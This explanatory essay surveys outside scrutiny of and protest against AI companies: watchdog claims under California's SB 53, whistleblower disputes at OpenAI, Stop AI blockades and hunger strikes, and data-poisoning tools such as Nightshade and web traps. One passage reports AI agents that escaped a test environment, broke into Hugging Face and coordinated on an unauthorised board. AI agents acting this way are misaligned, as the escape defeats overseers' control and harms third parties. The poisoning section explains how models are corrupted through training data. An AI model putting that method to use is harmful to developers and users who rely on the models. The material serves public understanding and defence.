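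Within weeks, a watchdog accused OpenAI of breaking the law. In February the company had released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that Altman said was the first to reach the "high" level for cybersecurity risk in OpenAI's framework. At that level, the framework called for extra safeguards against a model deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding its abilities. The watchdog, the Midas Project, compared the framework with the release and found no sign that OpenAI had put these safeguards in place beforehand, according to *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026).

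OpenAI denied it. The company said that its framework was ambiguously worded and that it had meant to require the safeguards only for models that combined high cyber risk with long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. It had explained this in the safety report released with the model. Its tests and internal experts had found no such autonomy in GPT-5.3-Codex, so the company considered the safeguards unnecessary.

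The Midas Project replied that OpenAI could not show that the model lacked autonomy, since an earlier and weaker OpenAI model had already topped international benchmarks for completing tasks alone. OpenAI acknowledged that it had no definitive test of long-range autonomy and relied on substitutes. The group also argued that if the wording was unclear, OpenAI should have clarified it before the release.

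The second answer is more convincing than the first. A high benchmark score doesn't settle whether a model crosses a threshold that nobody can yet measure well. But OpenAI wrote the framework, had months to correct it before the law took effect, and offered its narrower reading only when it released a model that the broader reading would have covered. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, also thought the original text was clear. His view carries some weight, but he is not neutral, because Encode sponsored SB 53, according to a California State Assembly bill analysis.

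The watchdog could take the claim no further, because only California's Attorney General can seek penalties for a breach. The Attorney General's office told Nolan it would neither confirm nor deny an investigation. The claim therefore remained an allegation, which OpenAI disputed.

Even a successful case might cost OpenAI little. Nolan wrote that fines could run into the millions, but *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI*, by the law firm Latham & Watkins, puts the maximum penalty at $1 million, which the law applies to each violation. Legislators had cut the maximum from $10 million while amending the bill, according to the California State Assembly. They also exempted misleading statements made in good faith and on reasonable grounds. That exemption could protect OpenAI's description of its own compliance, but it would not excuse a failure to follow the framework, which is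 the more serious part of the Midas Project's claim.

### Warnings and leaks from employees

Outsiders learn of some evidence only when an employee discloses it. In May 2024 the news site Vox published leaked documents showing that OpenAI could take back shares that departing employees had earned if they refused to sign a promise never to criticise the company. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, apologised, and the company released former employees from the promise. The next month 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter asking for a "right to warn". They argued that ordinary whistleblower laws gave them little protection, because those laws cover reports of illegal activity and much of what worried them was legal.

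SB 53 met part of this demand. It protects employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of serious safety incidents. They may report a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, even if nobody has broken a law, and a company that punishes them can face a lawsuit and have to pay their legal costs. Large developers must also give staff an anonymous way to report concerns internally. But the protection against punishment covers only reports to the Attorney General, federal authorities, or managers and colleagues with the power to investigate, so this part of the law doesn't protect an employee who goes to a newspaper or a watchdog. It doesn't protect contractors either, because the legislature removed them from the bill.

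Since August 2026, the European Union's whistleblower rules have protected staff who report breaches of the AI Act, the bloc's main AI law. The European Commission opened an anonymous reporting channel in November 2025. In the United States, Senator Chuck Grassley introduced a bill in May 2025 to protect AI whistleblowers nationwide.

In October 2026, OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Jasmine Wang, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni. *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers accused of sharing confidential company information* (Sinkewicz, 2026) relayed a *Wall Street Journal* report that they had allegedly passed confidential information to an outside AI safety organisation, a kind of disclosure that SB 53 does not cover. OpenAI confirmed only that they had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures" (quoted in Geo News, *OpenAI firings*, 2026).

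The three replied with a public letter to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies. They accused the company of putting corporate interests before safety and said that the way it handled the dismissals would discourage colleagues from speaking freely. Geo News' *OpenAI says it has fired three researchers for violating sensitive information policy* (2026) reports that they also denied being the source of a September article in *The Information*, a technology news site, about security concerns over OpenAI's latest model. On 9 October OpenAI said that it had never dismissed anyone for raising concerns, and that its investigation had found a "significant breach of trust" beyond what the letter described. In that statement, which ETV Bharat's *Parted Ways For 'Breach Of Trust'* (2026) reproduces, OpenAI did not say what the further breach was, so outsiders cannot check the claim.

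Both accounts could be largely true. The researchers may have broken a confidentiality rule, and their dismissal may still frighten colleagues who have legitimate concerns. In a similar dispute in 2024, OpenAI fired Leopold Aschenbrenner over an alleged leak. He said he had only sent outside researchers a safety document for comment, with the sensitive parts removed. Safety researchers often need outside advice, and OpenAI says many of its staff work productively with independent safety organisations. But the company decides which of these exchanges count as collaboration and which as leaks.

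When an employee resigns and speaks openly, readers can judge the critic's experience and motives, which they cannot do with an anonymous leaker. David Robinson, a key figure in OpenAI's Safety Systems team, left in September 2026 and wrote in *The Atlantic* that the company's "unimpeded optimism" had made things dangerous. But someone who resigns loses access to new information, so their criticism soon goes out of date.

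In 2026, an AI researcher turned whistleblower publicly suggested, without offering evidence, that Chinese spies had infiltrated OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Daily Sabah's *OpenAI employee arrested over alleged planting of listening device*.

### Covert entry and the recorder at OpenAI

No activist is known to have infiltrated a frontier AI laboratory, as Alex Pacheco infiltrated the Silver Spring monkey laboratory. Industry insiders are reportedly behind Poison Fountain, a data-poisoning project, but nobody has confirmed who they are.

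The case closest in method began at OpenAI on about 30 September 2026, when staff found an audio recorder hidden behind a television in an executive conference room in San Francisco. On 9 October the FBI arrested Abdulrahman Alfozan, a 35-year-old Saudi engineer who had joined the company in July 2025. Prosecutors charged him with using or trying to use a device to intercept conversations, according to the US Department of Justice's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026). He has pleaded not guilty and faces up to five years in prison if convicted.

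Prosecutors allege that Alfozan installed the recorder on about 28 September. The room, which he had no authority to use, had no camera at the time, but other cameras in the office filmed him nearby on several dates. After the discovery, OpenAI installed a camera inside that allegedly filmed him checking behind the television. The complaint also cites searches for rooms where executives met and chatbot prompts about recording devices, sent from an account linked to his wife, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Here's what we know about the man* (2026). Prosecutors have not accused her of a crime. OpenAI called the device "sophisticated", though the complaint identified it as a small circuit board that Amazon sells for $24.

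Officials made the case sound like espionage from the start. In the US Department of Justice's announcement, Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, spoke of protecting American technology from "foreign threats", and the FBI director called such work a counterintelligence priority. The charge was much narrower. The complaint did not explain what Alfozan wanted to do with the recordings, according to The Korea Times' *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room* (2026). By 15 October the department had not publicly identified a motive or alleged that he worked for a foreign government, according to Anews' *Former OpenAI engineer booked flight to Saudi Arabia before arrest* (2026).

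In later filings, prosecutors suggested a possible motive but did not establish one. In an 18 October memorandum, they said that a member of the Saudi royal family had repeatedly urged Alfozan over WhatsApp to come home and join a Saudi AI initiative. He allegedly agreed but wanted to wait until he had earned his OpenAI shares, according to CBS News' *Ex-OpenAI engineer accused of planting bug in office*. In a 23 November filing, prosecutors reported hundreds of audio files on his computer. Dozens were recordings of OpenAI meetings or conversations from September, and many of those included what "may be trade secrets", according to The Straits Times' *Detained ex-OpenAI engineer likely captured secrets on hidden bug, US says*. Alfozan denies stealing secrets for Saudi Arabia, and his lawyer says he has no special or covert ties to its government.

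The courts have so far considered only the narrow charge. In mid-November prosecutors said they were "not aware of any" evidence of espionage, theft of trade secrets or work for a foreign government, according to The Times of Israel's *US judge orders release of Saudi engineer suspected of bugging OpenAI HQ*. On 24 November a magistrate judge, Alex Tse, ordered Alfozan's release on a $1 million bond and said there was "no spy story" before the court. The next day prosecutors filed a motion to send him back to jail, again citing his Saudi connections, according to KQED's *Federal Prosecutors Want to Revoke Release of Alleged OpenAI Spy*. The court had set his trial for 20 January 2027, but his lawyers planned to ask for a delay.

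If prosecutors prove their case, Alfozan's conduct would count as infiltration, but that would not make him an activist. Neither the Justice Department's announcement nor the reported court filings describe him as objecting to AI or wanting to slow it down or warn the public. If prosecutors are right about the messages, he planned to go on working in AI for another country.

The proven insider case at a major AI developer was also unrelated to activism. In January 2026, a jury convicted former Google engineer Linwei Ding of stealing thousands of pages of confidential AI documents for the benefit of China, according to the US Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty Of Economic Espionage*.

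Infiltration by activists would probably harm the people who monitor companies lawfully. A company that found even one recorder would have good reason to restrict who can attend meetings and read internal documents. Those restrictions would also affect safety researchers who want to consult outsiders.

### Evaluators inside the companies

Outsiders can also observe a company more openly, at its invitation. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that frontier companies let independent evaluators work inside them, and committed his own company to doing so. Altman promised OpenAI would match the commitment. On 9 October OpenAI said it was still finalising contracts with outside assessors and would announce details in the coming weeks, according to ETV Bharat. The three researchers it had just fired urged the company in their letter to keep this promise.

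That summer, outside researchers with access to OpenAI found details of an attack that nobody could have learned from a system card. In July OpenAI's AI agents, programs that carry out tasks by themselves, had escaped from a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. OpenAI let two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, use its offices for six days to investigate, according to Geo News. METR reported in August that about 700 agents had taken part in the attack and had exchanged messages on an unauthorised board.

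AI companies that grant access to evaluators can attach conditions. When METR evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5 in 2025, it disclosed that OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the report before publication. An embedded evaluator who needs that approval may find a serious problem and be unable to tell the public. The Midas Project has no contract that OpenAI could end, and it needs nobody's permission to publish.

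The value of the new arrangement will therefore depend largely on the contracts: who picks the evaluators, who pays them, which models and records they can see, and whether they can publish findings the company dislikes. If Anthropic and OpenAI publish their terms, watchdogs could check them against the September promises the same way they check a safety framework.

### Can watchdogs know enough, and who watches them?

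Companies and other critics have two main objections to private monitoring. One is that outsiders cannot see what matters, and there is a lot of truth in this. Legislators narrowed some of SB 53's categories of reportable incident to cases of actual harm. They also removed risk assessments of models used only inside companies from the law's public disclosure rules, so developers send confidential summaries to a state agency instead. The attack on Hugging Face triggered no disclosure rule, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. In August OpenAI itself asked California to extend the law to models still in training.

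The objection is weaker when a watchdog is checking a public promise. The Midas Project could question the release of GPT-5.3-Codex with only OpenAI's framework, its safety report and Altman's statement about the risk level. It could not tell whether the model was dangerous, but its main claim did not depend on that. The objection applies more strongly to scorecards, because readers naturally take a "safety" grade as a measure of how safe a company is, when much of it measures how well the company documents its work.

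The other objection is that watchdogs are unaccountable. Voters did not choose them, and a company that gets a bad grade has no right of appeal. When the staff is small, one person's judgement can decide what counts as a violation. Watchdogs depend on donors, but this can make the problem worse if the donors prefer alarming results.

These groups still face some checks. Defamation law applies to them, and they usually publish their evidence, so a company can point out a mistake. Journalists can also give a company's response more prominence. After publishing its story on the SB 53 claim, *Fortune* changed the headline to make clear that OpenAI disputed the allegation, and moved the company's denial higher up. These checks work better on specific claims backed by a document than on a broad grade, which rests on so many small judgements that a company would struggle to prove it wrong.

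A watchdog's lack of official authority also limits the damage it can do when it is wrong. It cannot fine a company, search its offices or stop a release. An unfair accusation can hurt a company's reputation, but OpenAI has far more money and press attention to answer a claim than the Midas Project had to make it. By contrast, someone who blocks a laboratory's doors or damages its data does harm before anyone has checked whether their accusation is true.

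## Blockades and hunger strikes, 2023 to 2025

The activists who first blocked OpenAI's doors had come from PauseAI, which forbids its members to take part in blockades and similar actions. PauseAI took its name from a March 2023 open letter by the Future of Life Institute, which called for a six-month pause in training the most powerful AI systems. PauseAI held its first protest that year outside Microsoft's lobbying office in Brussels.

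### What PauseAI allows

Everyone who joins a PauseAI protest accepts the eight rules in its *Protesters Code of Conduct*. They promise to obey the law, avoid physical and verbal aggression, cooperate with the police and report anyone who breaks the rules. The code justifies nonviolence on practical grounds, calling violence "the quickest way to undermine our message". Its last rule, "Action over doom", asks protesters to focus on solutions. PauseAI's separate *Code of Conduct*, which covers the whole community, lists penalties ranging from an informal reminder to a permanent ban and referral to the authorities.

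Holly Elmore's PauseAI US says it has stricter controls. Its volunteers sign an agreement to remain nonviolent and obey the law. Organisers talk to the authorities and the site's security guards before a protest, reject signs that show blood, and assign a volunteer to keep the pavement clear. PauseAI US published this description in November 2025, when it wanted to distance itself from Stop AI, so everyday practice may have been looser.

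These rules allow a protest to embarrass a company but not to stop anyone from going to work. In June 2025, for example, PauseAI staged a mock trial outside Google DeepMind's London office. It accused the company, as a watchdog's report might, of breaking the promises about safety testing that it had made at the Seoul summit.

### Stop AI breaks away

Sam Kirchner, a former electrical engineering technician from Seattle, was campaigning under the name "No AGI" when he and PauseAI US held a joint protest outside OpenAI's San Francisco office on 12 February 2024. The protest followed PauseAI's rules, but Kirchner and Guido Reichstadter also wanted to chain themselves to OpenAI's doors, and PauseAI's leaders refused. The two men started Stop AI later that year.

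Reichstadter had far more experience of breaking the law in protest. In 2022 he protested the Supreme Court's decision to end the constitutional right to abortion by chaining himself to a security fence and climbing a bridge in Washington, Goldman reports. The same year he fasted for 14 days to press the mayor of Miami-Dade County to declare a climate emergency. He left two teenage children in Miami to join the campaign in California, where most of Stop AI's few members lived together for a time in a house in West Oakland, according to KQED's *OpenAI Critic Arrested for SF Protest Ahead of Activist Group's Criminal Trial*. Wynd Kaufmyn, the third main figure in the blockades, had taught computing at City College of San Francisco for more than 40 years.

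Stop AI also consulted Gene Sharp's *The Methods of Nonviolent Action* (1973), a catalogue of tactics that includes sit-ins, "nonviolent obstruction" and "seeking imprisonment". In its proposal, Stop AI cites Just Stop Oil as proof that blocking roads and entrances works, crediting the campaign with forcing the British Parliament to end new oil and gas licences. The example is doubtful because the policy came from the Labour Party, which had promised it before winning the 2024 election and whose leader had condemned the roadblocks.

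The proposal goes well beyond Stop AI's central demand, a permanent global ban on smarter-than-human AI. It would outlaw all AI-generated text, images, audio and video, destroy what already exists, and let each profession vote on banning AI tools that threatened its jobs. Governments would track computer hardware as closely as they track supplies for nuclear weapons. A new US agency would enforce the rules. Its staff would have to believe that nobody can ever control a superintelligence, which would bar them from changing their minds in response to evidence.

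The campaign was to begin in the United States, where the leading companies are, and then help people in China and Russia peacefully resist their own governments. Under the proposal, members should be "prepared to die in that peaceful resistance", and the group pledges never to turn violent and to condemn anyone who does.

Kirchner thought PauseAI seemed radical only to people in the technology business. He said in a 2024 press release that stopping AGI altogether was not radical to the general public either. Stop AI was openly hostile to researchers who worried about AI but did not join its campaign. According to Transformer, one of its protesters climbed on stage in February 2025 at a conference of effective altruists, whose movement funds much AI safety work, and called the speaker, Neil Buddy Shah, a murderer. Shah chaired the trust that helps choose Anthropic's board. In April a protester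 shouted during an event with Yoshua Bengio, a leading AI scientist who has himself warned of extinction.

### Blocking OpenAI's offices

Stop AI held its first blockades in autumn 2024. The 2024 dates come from an event page the group posted before its expected trial.

| Date | Action | Police and courts |
|---|---|---|
| 12 September 2024 | Blocked the road in front of OpenAI's Third Street office | Charges against Kirchner and Reichstadter |
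| 24 September 2024 | Blocked the entrance to the Florida Street office | Charges against both men |
| 21 October 2024 | Blocked the Florida Street entrance again, in a sit-in announced beforehand | Charges against both men |
| 22 February 2025 | Chained the front doors on Third Street and sat in front of them | Three arrests, by Transformer's count |
| 4 December 2025 | Reichstadter returned to OpenAI's headquarters alone, allegedly against a court order | Jailed without bond |

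The organiser who announced the October sit-in explained the plan in *Why Stop AI is barricading OpenAI*. The protesters would block the gate, accept arrest, and return after each release until a judge kept them in jail to await trial. At trial they would use the necessity defence, the claim that they had broken the law to prevent a greater and imminent harm. The organiser hoped winning would leave them free to keep blocking OpenAI's doors. That was too optimistic, because an acquittal, like Greenpeace's in 2000, would have set no precedent.

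The courts moved much more slowly than the plan assumed. The first trial date was 6 January 2025, but by December 2025 the court had postponed the case to 29 January 2026. The defendants were free to protest in the meantime, and they already faced charges from the previous year when they blocked OpenAI again in February 2025. Kaufmyn was the first to stand trial, and a jury convicted her in 2026 over the February 2025 blockade.

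A KQED reporter watched that blockade. Kirchner announced through a bullhorn that the group was locking the doors, and Reichstadter claimed a "right of necessity" before he put a steel chain through the handles. The office was closed that Saturday, so the chain can't have stopped much work. The defendants nevertheless readily said that their protests had prevented OpenAI from doing business. They wanted a trial so they could put the risk of extinction before a jury.

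The blockades were more successful as publicity. Reichstadter said they drew attention around the world and led to a subpoena ordering Sam Altman to testify. A member of the defence team served it in November 2025 by walking on stage while Altman was being interviewed alongside the basketball coach Steve Kerr, which made national news. Altman's lawyers tried to have the subpoena thrown out, but on 21 November a judge left the decision to whoever would preside over the trial.

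Readers who shared some of the group's worries criticised its message. Its press release for the October sit-in put the probability that AGI would cause human extinction above 99%. One reader of the organiser's post warned that only a fringe minority of experts believed this figure, and that it made the group look like "an easily dismissible crank". Another replied that climate activists had succeeded despite going beyond the science. The organiser defended the 99% figure as a long-term risk, but largely accepted the criticism of the press release and also doubted other parts of it. The release cited polls in which AI experts gave a 14–30% chance of extinction, but the upper figure came from a small, self-selected survey. The organiser also thought the idea that AGI could arrive within a year made no sense.

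That disagreement over timing mattered because the necessity defence requires an imminent harm. Kaufmyn said in November 2025 that the group saw a credible risk of extinction within one to three years. The organiser thought the defence could rest on harms AI companies were already causing. Such harms are easier to prove but much less likely to excuse a crime.

### The hunger strikes of September 2025

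On 1 September 2025 Reichstadter, then 45, began a hunger strike outside Anthropic's San Francisco headquarters. Michaël Trazzi, a former AI researcher, and Denys Sheremet began fasting outside Google DeepMind's London office a few days later.

Reichstadter demanded that Anthropic stop endangering lives by developing AI and use its resources to end the global race through international negotiations, according to The San Francisco Standard's *Hunger strikers in SF and London* (2025). He also demanded that its chief executive, Dario Amodei, explain what gave him the right to risk other people's lives. On the first day he gave a security guard a letter asking Amodei for a meeting, and he promised to fast until Amodei agreed.

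Trazzi made a narrower request, that DeepMind halt development if the other companies did too. In *Hunger strike #2, this time in front of DeepMind*, he also called on the company's managers and employees to do everything they could to stop the race.

| Striker | Place | Length | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guido Reichstadter | Anthropic, San Francisco | About a month | No reported meeting with Amodei |
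| Michaël Trazzi | Google DeepMind, London | About a week | Fainted; stopped on the advice of two doctors |
| Denys Sheremet | Google DeepMind, London | 16 days | Stopped without a promise from the company |

The figure for Sheremet may not be exact, because it comes from Eulerpool's *Dramatic Hunger Strike Against Uncontrolled AI Development*, which gets Reichstadter's age wrong by 11 years. Anthropic had not responded publicly two weeks into Reichstadter's strike. Google DeepMind told reporters that safety had always been a priority, but it did not make the promise Trazzi wanted.

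A blockade pressures a company by obstructing it, while a hunger strike pressures its target to make a concession or appear willing to let the striker die as their health worsens. This works best when the target is responsible for keeping the striker alive, as a prison is, and when the demand is small. British suffragettes who refused food in prison forced the government to choose between force-feeding them and releasing them. Anthropic was not responsible for keeping Reichstadter alive on the pavement outside, and his first demand would have ended the company's main business.

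He was relying on conscience instead. Gandhi thought that a fast could reform someone who cared about the person fasting, but should not be used to extort concessions from an opponent. Anthropic was a sensible choice on this view because its chief executive, Amodei, had signed a public statement that AI carries a risk of extinction. Reichstadter hoped that some of its staff would act on that risk. He told Sheremet the biblical story in which God agrees to spare Sodom if Abraham can find ten righteous people there, and wondered whether Anthropic had ten people of integrity.

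Some people who feared superintelligence as much as he did objected, partly because they saw a hunger strike as a kind of blackmail. They argued that it shows how strongly the striker feels but not whether the striker is right, and that a company that gave in would encourage others to starve themselves for the opposite demand, such as faster work on medical AI. This is a good argument against halting a company's research because somebody is fasting, but a weak one against granting a meeting, which would have taken Amodei an hour.

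Another objection was that a company that stopped alone would lose its lead to less careful rivals. Anthropic has long used this argument to defend its own work. Trazzi's demand avoided this objection, because DeepMind would have had to stop only if its competitors did. Reichstadter's call for negotiations only partly addressed it, because he also wanted Anthropic to stop at once.

The third worry was about the strikers and anyone who might copy them. Phoebe Thomas Sorgen, a 71-year-old activist who had become concerned about AI only about three months earlier, told The San Francisco Standard that she might start her own fast.

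### Kirchner's disappearance, November 2025

By that autumn Stop AI's members disagreed about how frightening their message should be. The group had advertised a protest in July under the slogan "Stop AI, Or We're All Gonna Die!", with a press release that listed Kirchner as a contact (Stop AI, 2025). On 28 October members elected a new leader, Matthew Hall, who wanted to sound more hopeful.

According to Hall and Kaufmyn, Kirchner argued with the others on Sunday 16 November over the wording for a coming demonstration and walked out of the meeting. Hall says Kirchner came to him that evening and demanded access to the group's money. When Hall refused, Kirchner allegedly punched him several times in the head. The next morning Kirchner was apologetic, but told Hall that "the nonviolence ship has sailed for me". Members called the San Francisco police, but as far as Hall and Kaufmyn knew, the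 police did not act on the call.

Stop AI said in a public statement on 22 November that Kirchner had accepted responsibility and agreed to acknowledge publicly what he had done. It said members were still in touch with him on the evening of 20 November and did not believe he had a weapon or posed an immediate threat.

Shortly before 4 a.m. on Friday, Kirchner posted online that he was no longer part of Stop AI. He then missed a court hearing over the blockades, and the judge issued a warrant for his arrest. Stop AI members found his West Oakland home unlocked and empty, with his phone and laptop left behind and his bicycle gone. They contacted the police again and warned the major AI companies.

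WIRED reported that police received an emergency call just before 11 a.m. about a man threatening to harm people near OpenAI's offices. Callers said he had threatened to "murder people" at several of the company's sites, according to Goldman. On a recording of police radio, an officer or dispatcher named the suspect and said he might have bought weapons. OpenAI told its San Francisco staff to stay inside, sent them three photographs of him, and advised them to take off their badges when they left. A senior member of its security team said there was no sign of an active threat.

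These accounts disagree about the danger. Stop AI said it knew of no specific threat, only that Hall had been afraid Kirchner might get a weapon. People seem to have begun stating this fear as fact as they repeated it. Transformer, for example, reported that Kirchner had attacked a member who stopped him from trying to buy weapons, whereas the group's statement mentions only a refusal to give him money. Kirchner's friends made some of the emergency calls, so the police may have heard the same worries in stronger language. No published evidence shows that he had a weapon or went to OpenAI's offices that day.

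Kaufmyn and Thomas Sorgen suspected that Kirchner had gone camping, and friends searched for him for weeks. Goldman reported in April 2026 that he was still missing. In July, Omni's *Motståndet mot AI växer*, a Swedish summary of a *Wall Street Journal* article, reported that nobody knew where he was. Kirchner has never publicly given his side of the story, and his intentions remain unknown.

### How a small group polices its members

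Stop AI took most of the steps available to a small volunteer group. It denied Kirchner access to its money, expelled him, told the police and warned his possible targets. It also publicly named Kirchner, one of its founders, although WIRED had withheld his name, as the technology blog Techdirt points out. The statement is more credible than an ordinary denial because it damaged the group's reputation.

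Hall's refusal to give Kirchner the money was probably the most useful step, because it did not require knowing what Kirchner intended. The other steps required members to judge a friend's state of mind. They had lived with Kirchner, faced charges beside him and heard him commit to nonviolence many times. After he apologized, they handled the matter privately for several days, until he vanished. Five days now looks slow, but on the Monday Kirchner was sorry for the assault, and members had already called the police once.

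Expelling Kirchner also isolated him. PauseAI had cut ties with him for wanting to break the law, and Stop AI did so after he allegedly used violence. Both decisions were reasonable, since keeping him would have put other members at risk. But each one left him with fewer people who might have argued with him, and after the second he had no group.

Rules against violent talk have a similar weakness. The man later accused of attacking Altman's home in April 2026 had joined Stop AI's online forum months earlier and asked whether speaking about violence would get him banned. The group says it firmly told him yes, and he stopped posting. The rule may have prevented the moderators from learning what he was thinking.

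Stop AI's commitment to nonviolence also rested partly on a prediction. In its proposal, the group argues that peaceful movements succeed about twice as often as violent ones, and that violence "will not work". A member who stops believing this loses that reason to stay peaceful. Kirchner was reportedly frustrated by the movement's slow growth, and he believed that very little time was left. A moral rule against hurting people would not depend on how the campaign was going. Stop AI appealed to such a rule in November, when it said it wished no harm even to those developing superintelligence.

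Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a researcher who writes a newsletter critical of AI alarm, told Goldman that apocalyptic talk can radicalise young, anxious followers even if nobody calls for violence. Kirchner's case partly supports her view. Friends said he was suffering under the strain of his beliefs and was often afraid that AI would kill his sister. But Kaufmyn believed in the same danger, expected it very soon, and remained peaceful. The belief may have added to the pressure on Kirchner without being enough to explain what he allegedly did.

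After the crisis, Hall said the group would stop relying on fear and try to show that a different future was still possible, which is close to PauseAI's rule about "action over doom". He also wanted to help organise a global general strike. Reichstadter announced that the days left to stop superintelligence were "dwindling rapidly", then went back to OpenAI on 4 December and was arrested.

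## Poisoning training data, 2023 to 2026

Poisoning training data might affect a model being trained at a distant data centre, whereas chaining the doors of OpenAI's office does not. People can also attempt the poisoning from home.

Their aims differ widely. Artists who use a tool called Glaze want to stop others from copying their style. The makers of Nightshade, a related tool, want to make it risky or expensive to take material without permission. So do the makers of web traps, which feed worthless pages to the programs that collect training data. The organisers of Poison Fountain, an anonymous project that became public in January 2026, want to harm AI development itself.

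### How outsiders can affect a model

A language model learns by predicting the next word in a very large amount of text. After each batch, the training software slightly adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its predictions. Image generators learn in a similar way from captioned pictures. Much of this material comes from the public web, where programs called crawlers follow links and save the pages they find. Filters remove duplicates and obvious junk, but too much remains for people to read. Anyone who can publish a web page may therefore be able to influence a model without working for the company or having access to its systems.

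AIhub's *What is AI poisoning* (2025) gives the example of someone who creates many free web pages claiming that lettuce cures cancer. A model that trains on them may start repeating the claim to patients. The article also describes an experiment in which researchers replaced 0.001% of the tokens (words or pieces of words) in a training dataset with medical misinformation. The resulting models were more likely to spread harmful medical errors.

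Chatbots can also repeat falsehoods that were not in their training data. In *Poisoning AI Training Data*, the security expert Bruce Schneier quotes a journalist who published an invented ranking of tech reporters by how well they eat hot dogs. Leading chatbots were repeating it within 24 hours. Training a model takes much longer, so the chatbots had almost certainly found the page by searching the web. Deleting the page would probably fix such an error, but a falsehood learned in training stays in the model until the developer retrains or replaces it.

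### Glaze and Nightshade

Both tools come from Ben Zhao's laboratory at the University of Chicago, which began work on them in 2022 after artists asked for help, according to a French article, *Empoisonner les données d'une IA est-il un crime*.

Glaze protects an artist's personal style. Someone can imitate an artist by further training an existing image generator on that artist's pictures, often only 10 to 20 of them. *Glaze* (2023) describes how artists can interfere with this by making small changes to each picture before posting it. The picture looks almost the same to people, but if the method succeeds, a model trained on it learns a false version of the style and its imitations look like someone else's work, which harms only the imitator.

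Nightshade, which the laboratory released in January 2024, targets the image generator itself. A model converts each picture into a set of numbers, called features, that represent what the picture shows. Nightshade changes a picture of a dog so that its features resemble those of a cat, but the change is so slight that people still see a dog, and the caption still says "dog". A model trained on enough of these pictures produces cats when a user asks for dogs.

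Shan, Ding and colleagues (2023) pointed out in *Nightshade* that poisoning a large image generator could take fewer pictures than the millions researchers had generally assumed, because even a huge collection contains relatively few pictures of any one thing. In a widely used set of 600 million images, only about 0.1% had captions that mentioned dogs. Someone who wants to corrupt how a model draws dogs only has to outweigh those images.

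They tested this on four image generators. They trained one from scratch on a million captioned images and updated three existing models, including Stable Diffusion XL, with 100,000 new images each. They attacked 91 kinds of object and 30 art styles, one at a time, and used an automatic classifier and the judgments of 185 people to assess the results. The attack usually worked with about 100 altered pictures. It worked 70–80% of the time with 50 and more than 84% of the time with 200.

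The damage also spread to related concepts. After training on 100 altered pictures, Stable Diffusion XL got the targeted concept wrong 85% of the time and the most closely related concepts wrong 76% of the time. It got unrelated concepts wrong only 5% of the time, no worse than normal. Poisoning "fantasy art" also spoiled pictures in the style of the fantasy painter Michael Whelan, even when the request did not mention fantasy. When the researchers poisoned 250 concepts at once, the model could no longer produce meaningful images of anything.

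These results depend heavily on the set-up. The 100 altered pictures were mixed with only 100,000 new ones, few of which showed the same thing. Poisoning 250 concepts took 25,000 altered pictures, a quarter of the number of ordinary pictures in the update. When Shan and colleagues trained a model from scratch, the number of altered pictures they needed rose in proportion to the number of clean pictures of the concept, and averaged 2% of it. If that ratio held for a new model trained on all 600 million images, corrupting "dog" would take about 12,000 altered pictures.

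Artists could produce that many if they worked together. People downloaded Nightshade 250,000 times in its first five days, and Nightshade and Glaze nearly nine million times in total by April 2026, according to *Empoisonner les données d'une IA est-il un crime*. But someone who downloads a tool may never post a picture altered with it. The pictures would also have to end up in the same training set and push the same concept in the same false direction.

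Shan and colleagues present Nightshade as a deterrent to training on unlicensed pictures. Website owners can use a robots.txt file to tell crawlers which pages to leave alone, but crawlers can ignore it, and owners can't reliably tell whether an AI company has done so. If unlicensed pictures might damage a model, paying for licensed ones becomes the safer choice. The researchers told Google, Meta, Stability AI and OpenAI about Nightshade before publishing their results.

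### LightShed and the contest since

The threat only works if AI companies can't cheaply undo the changes. *LightShed* (Foerster, Behrouzi et al., 2025) showed that software can often do so. The software, also called LightShed, checks whether someone has altered a picture with a known tool, works out what the tool's changes look like from publicly available examples, and removes them. In tests it detected pictures protected by Nightshade with 99.98% accuracy and effectively removed the protection, according to the University of Cambridge, where Hanna Foerster is a doctoral student. Foerster concluded that artists who use tools like Nightshade still risk having companies train on their work without consent.

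Shan and colleagues argued that a company that detected a Nightshade picture would leave it out of training, which is what the artist wanted. LightShed weakens this argument because it also restores the picture, so a company can train on it anyway. However, its high accuracy applies to protection tools it has examples of, and a new tool might get past it for a while.

The next advance also helped the companies. *Off-The-Shelf Image-to-Image Models Are All You Need To Defeat Image Protection Schemes* (2026) reports that ordinary AI models for redrawing pictures can defeat such protections without purpose-built software. The researchers told the makers of the affected tools about the weakness and called for stronger protections.

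Sturdier tools may help for a time, but artists must protect a picture before they post it and can't strengthen the protection on copies that others have already collected. A company can keep those copies and clean them years later with software that didn't exist when the artist posted the picture. Glaze and Nightshade may still deter people who don't want the trouble of cleaning the pictures, but artists can't rely on them for long-term protection.

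### Web traps

A developer who goes by Aaron released Nepenthes, the best-known web trap, in January 2025 in response to crawlers overloading websites. He started planning it after Facebook's crawler had hit his site more than 30 million times, according to Ars Technica's *AI haters build tarpits to trap and trick AI scrapers*, and he hoped it would give robots.txt some "teeth". The trap leads crawlers into an endless maze of generated pages with no links leading out. The pages contain gibberish, which might also harm a model trained on them.

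A trap mainly wastes the crawler's time. For *Anti-AI in the Wild* (2026), Zhang, Jiang and colleagues sent a crawler into a similar trap called Iocaine. The crawler finished an ordinary website of comparable design after 395 requests. In the trap, it still had more than 5,000 addresses to visit when the researchers stopped it at 1,500 requests. Companies can also limit how many requests a crawler makes to one site, so a trap probably wastes little of a well-run crawler's time.

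Traps can also catch crawlers that obey robots.txt files. Zhang and colleagues found that the file on the Nepenthes developer's own site did not list the maze as off limits. Developers build many training datasets from Common Crawl, a public web archive that also serves people who have never overloaded anyone's website. Common Crawl stored 495 different pages from the maze in the first half of 2026, and one earlier page ended up in FineWeb, a public dataset for training language models.

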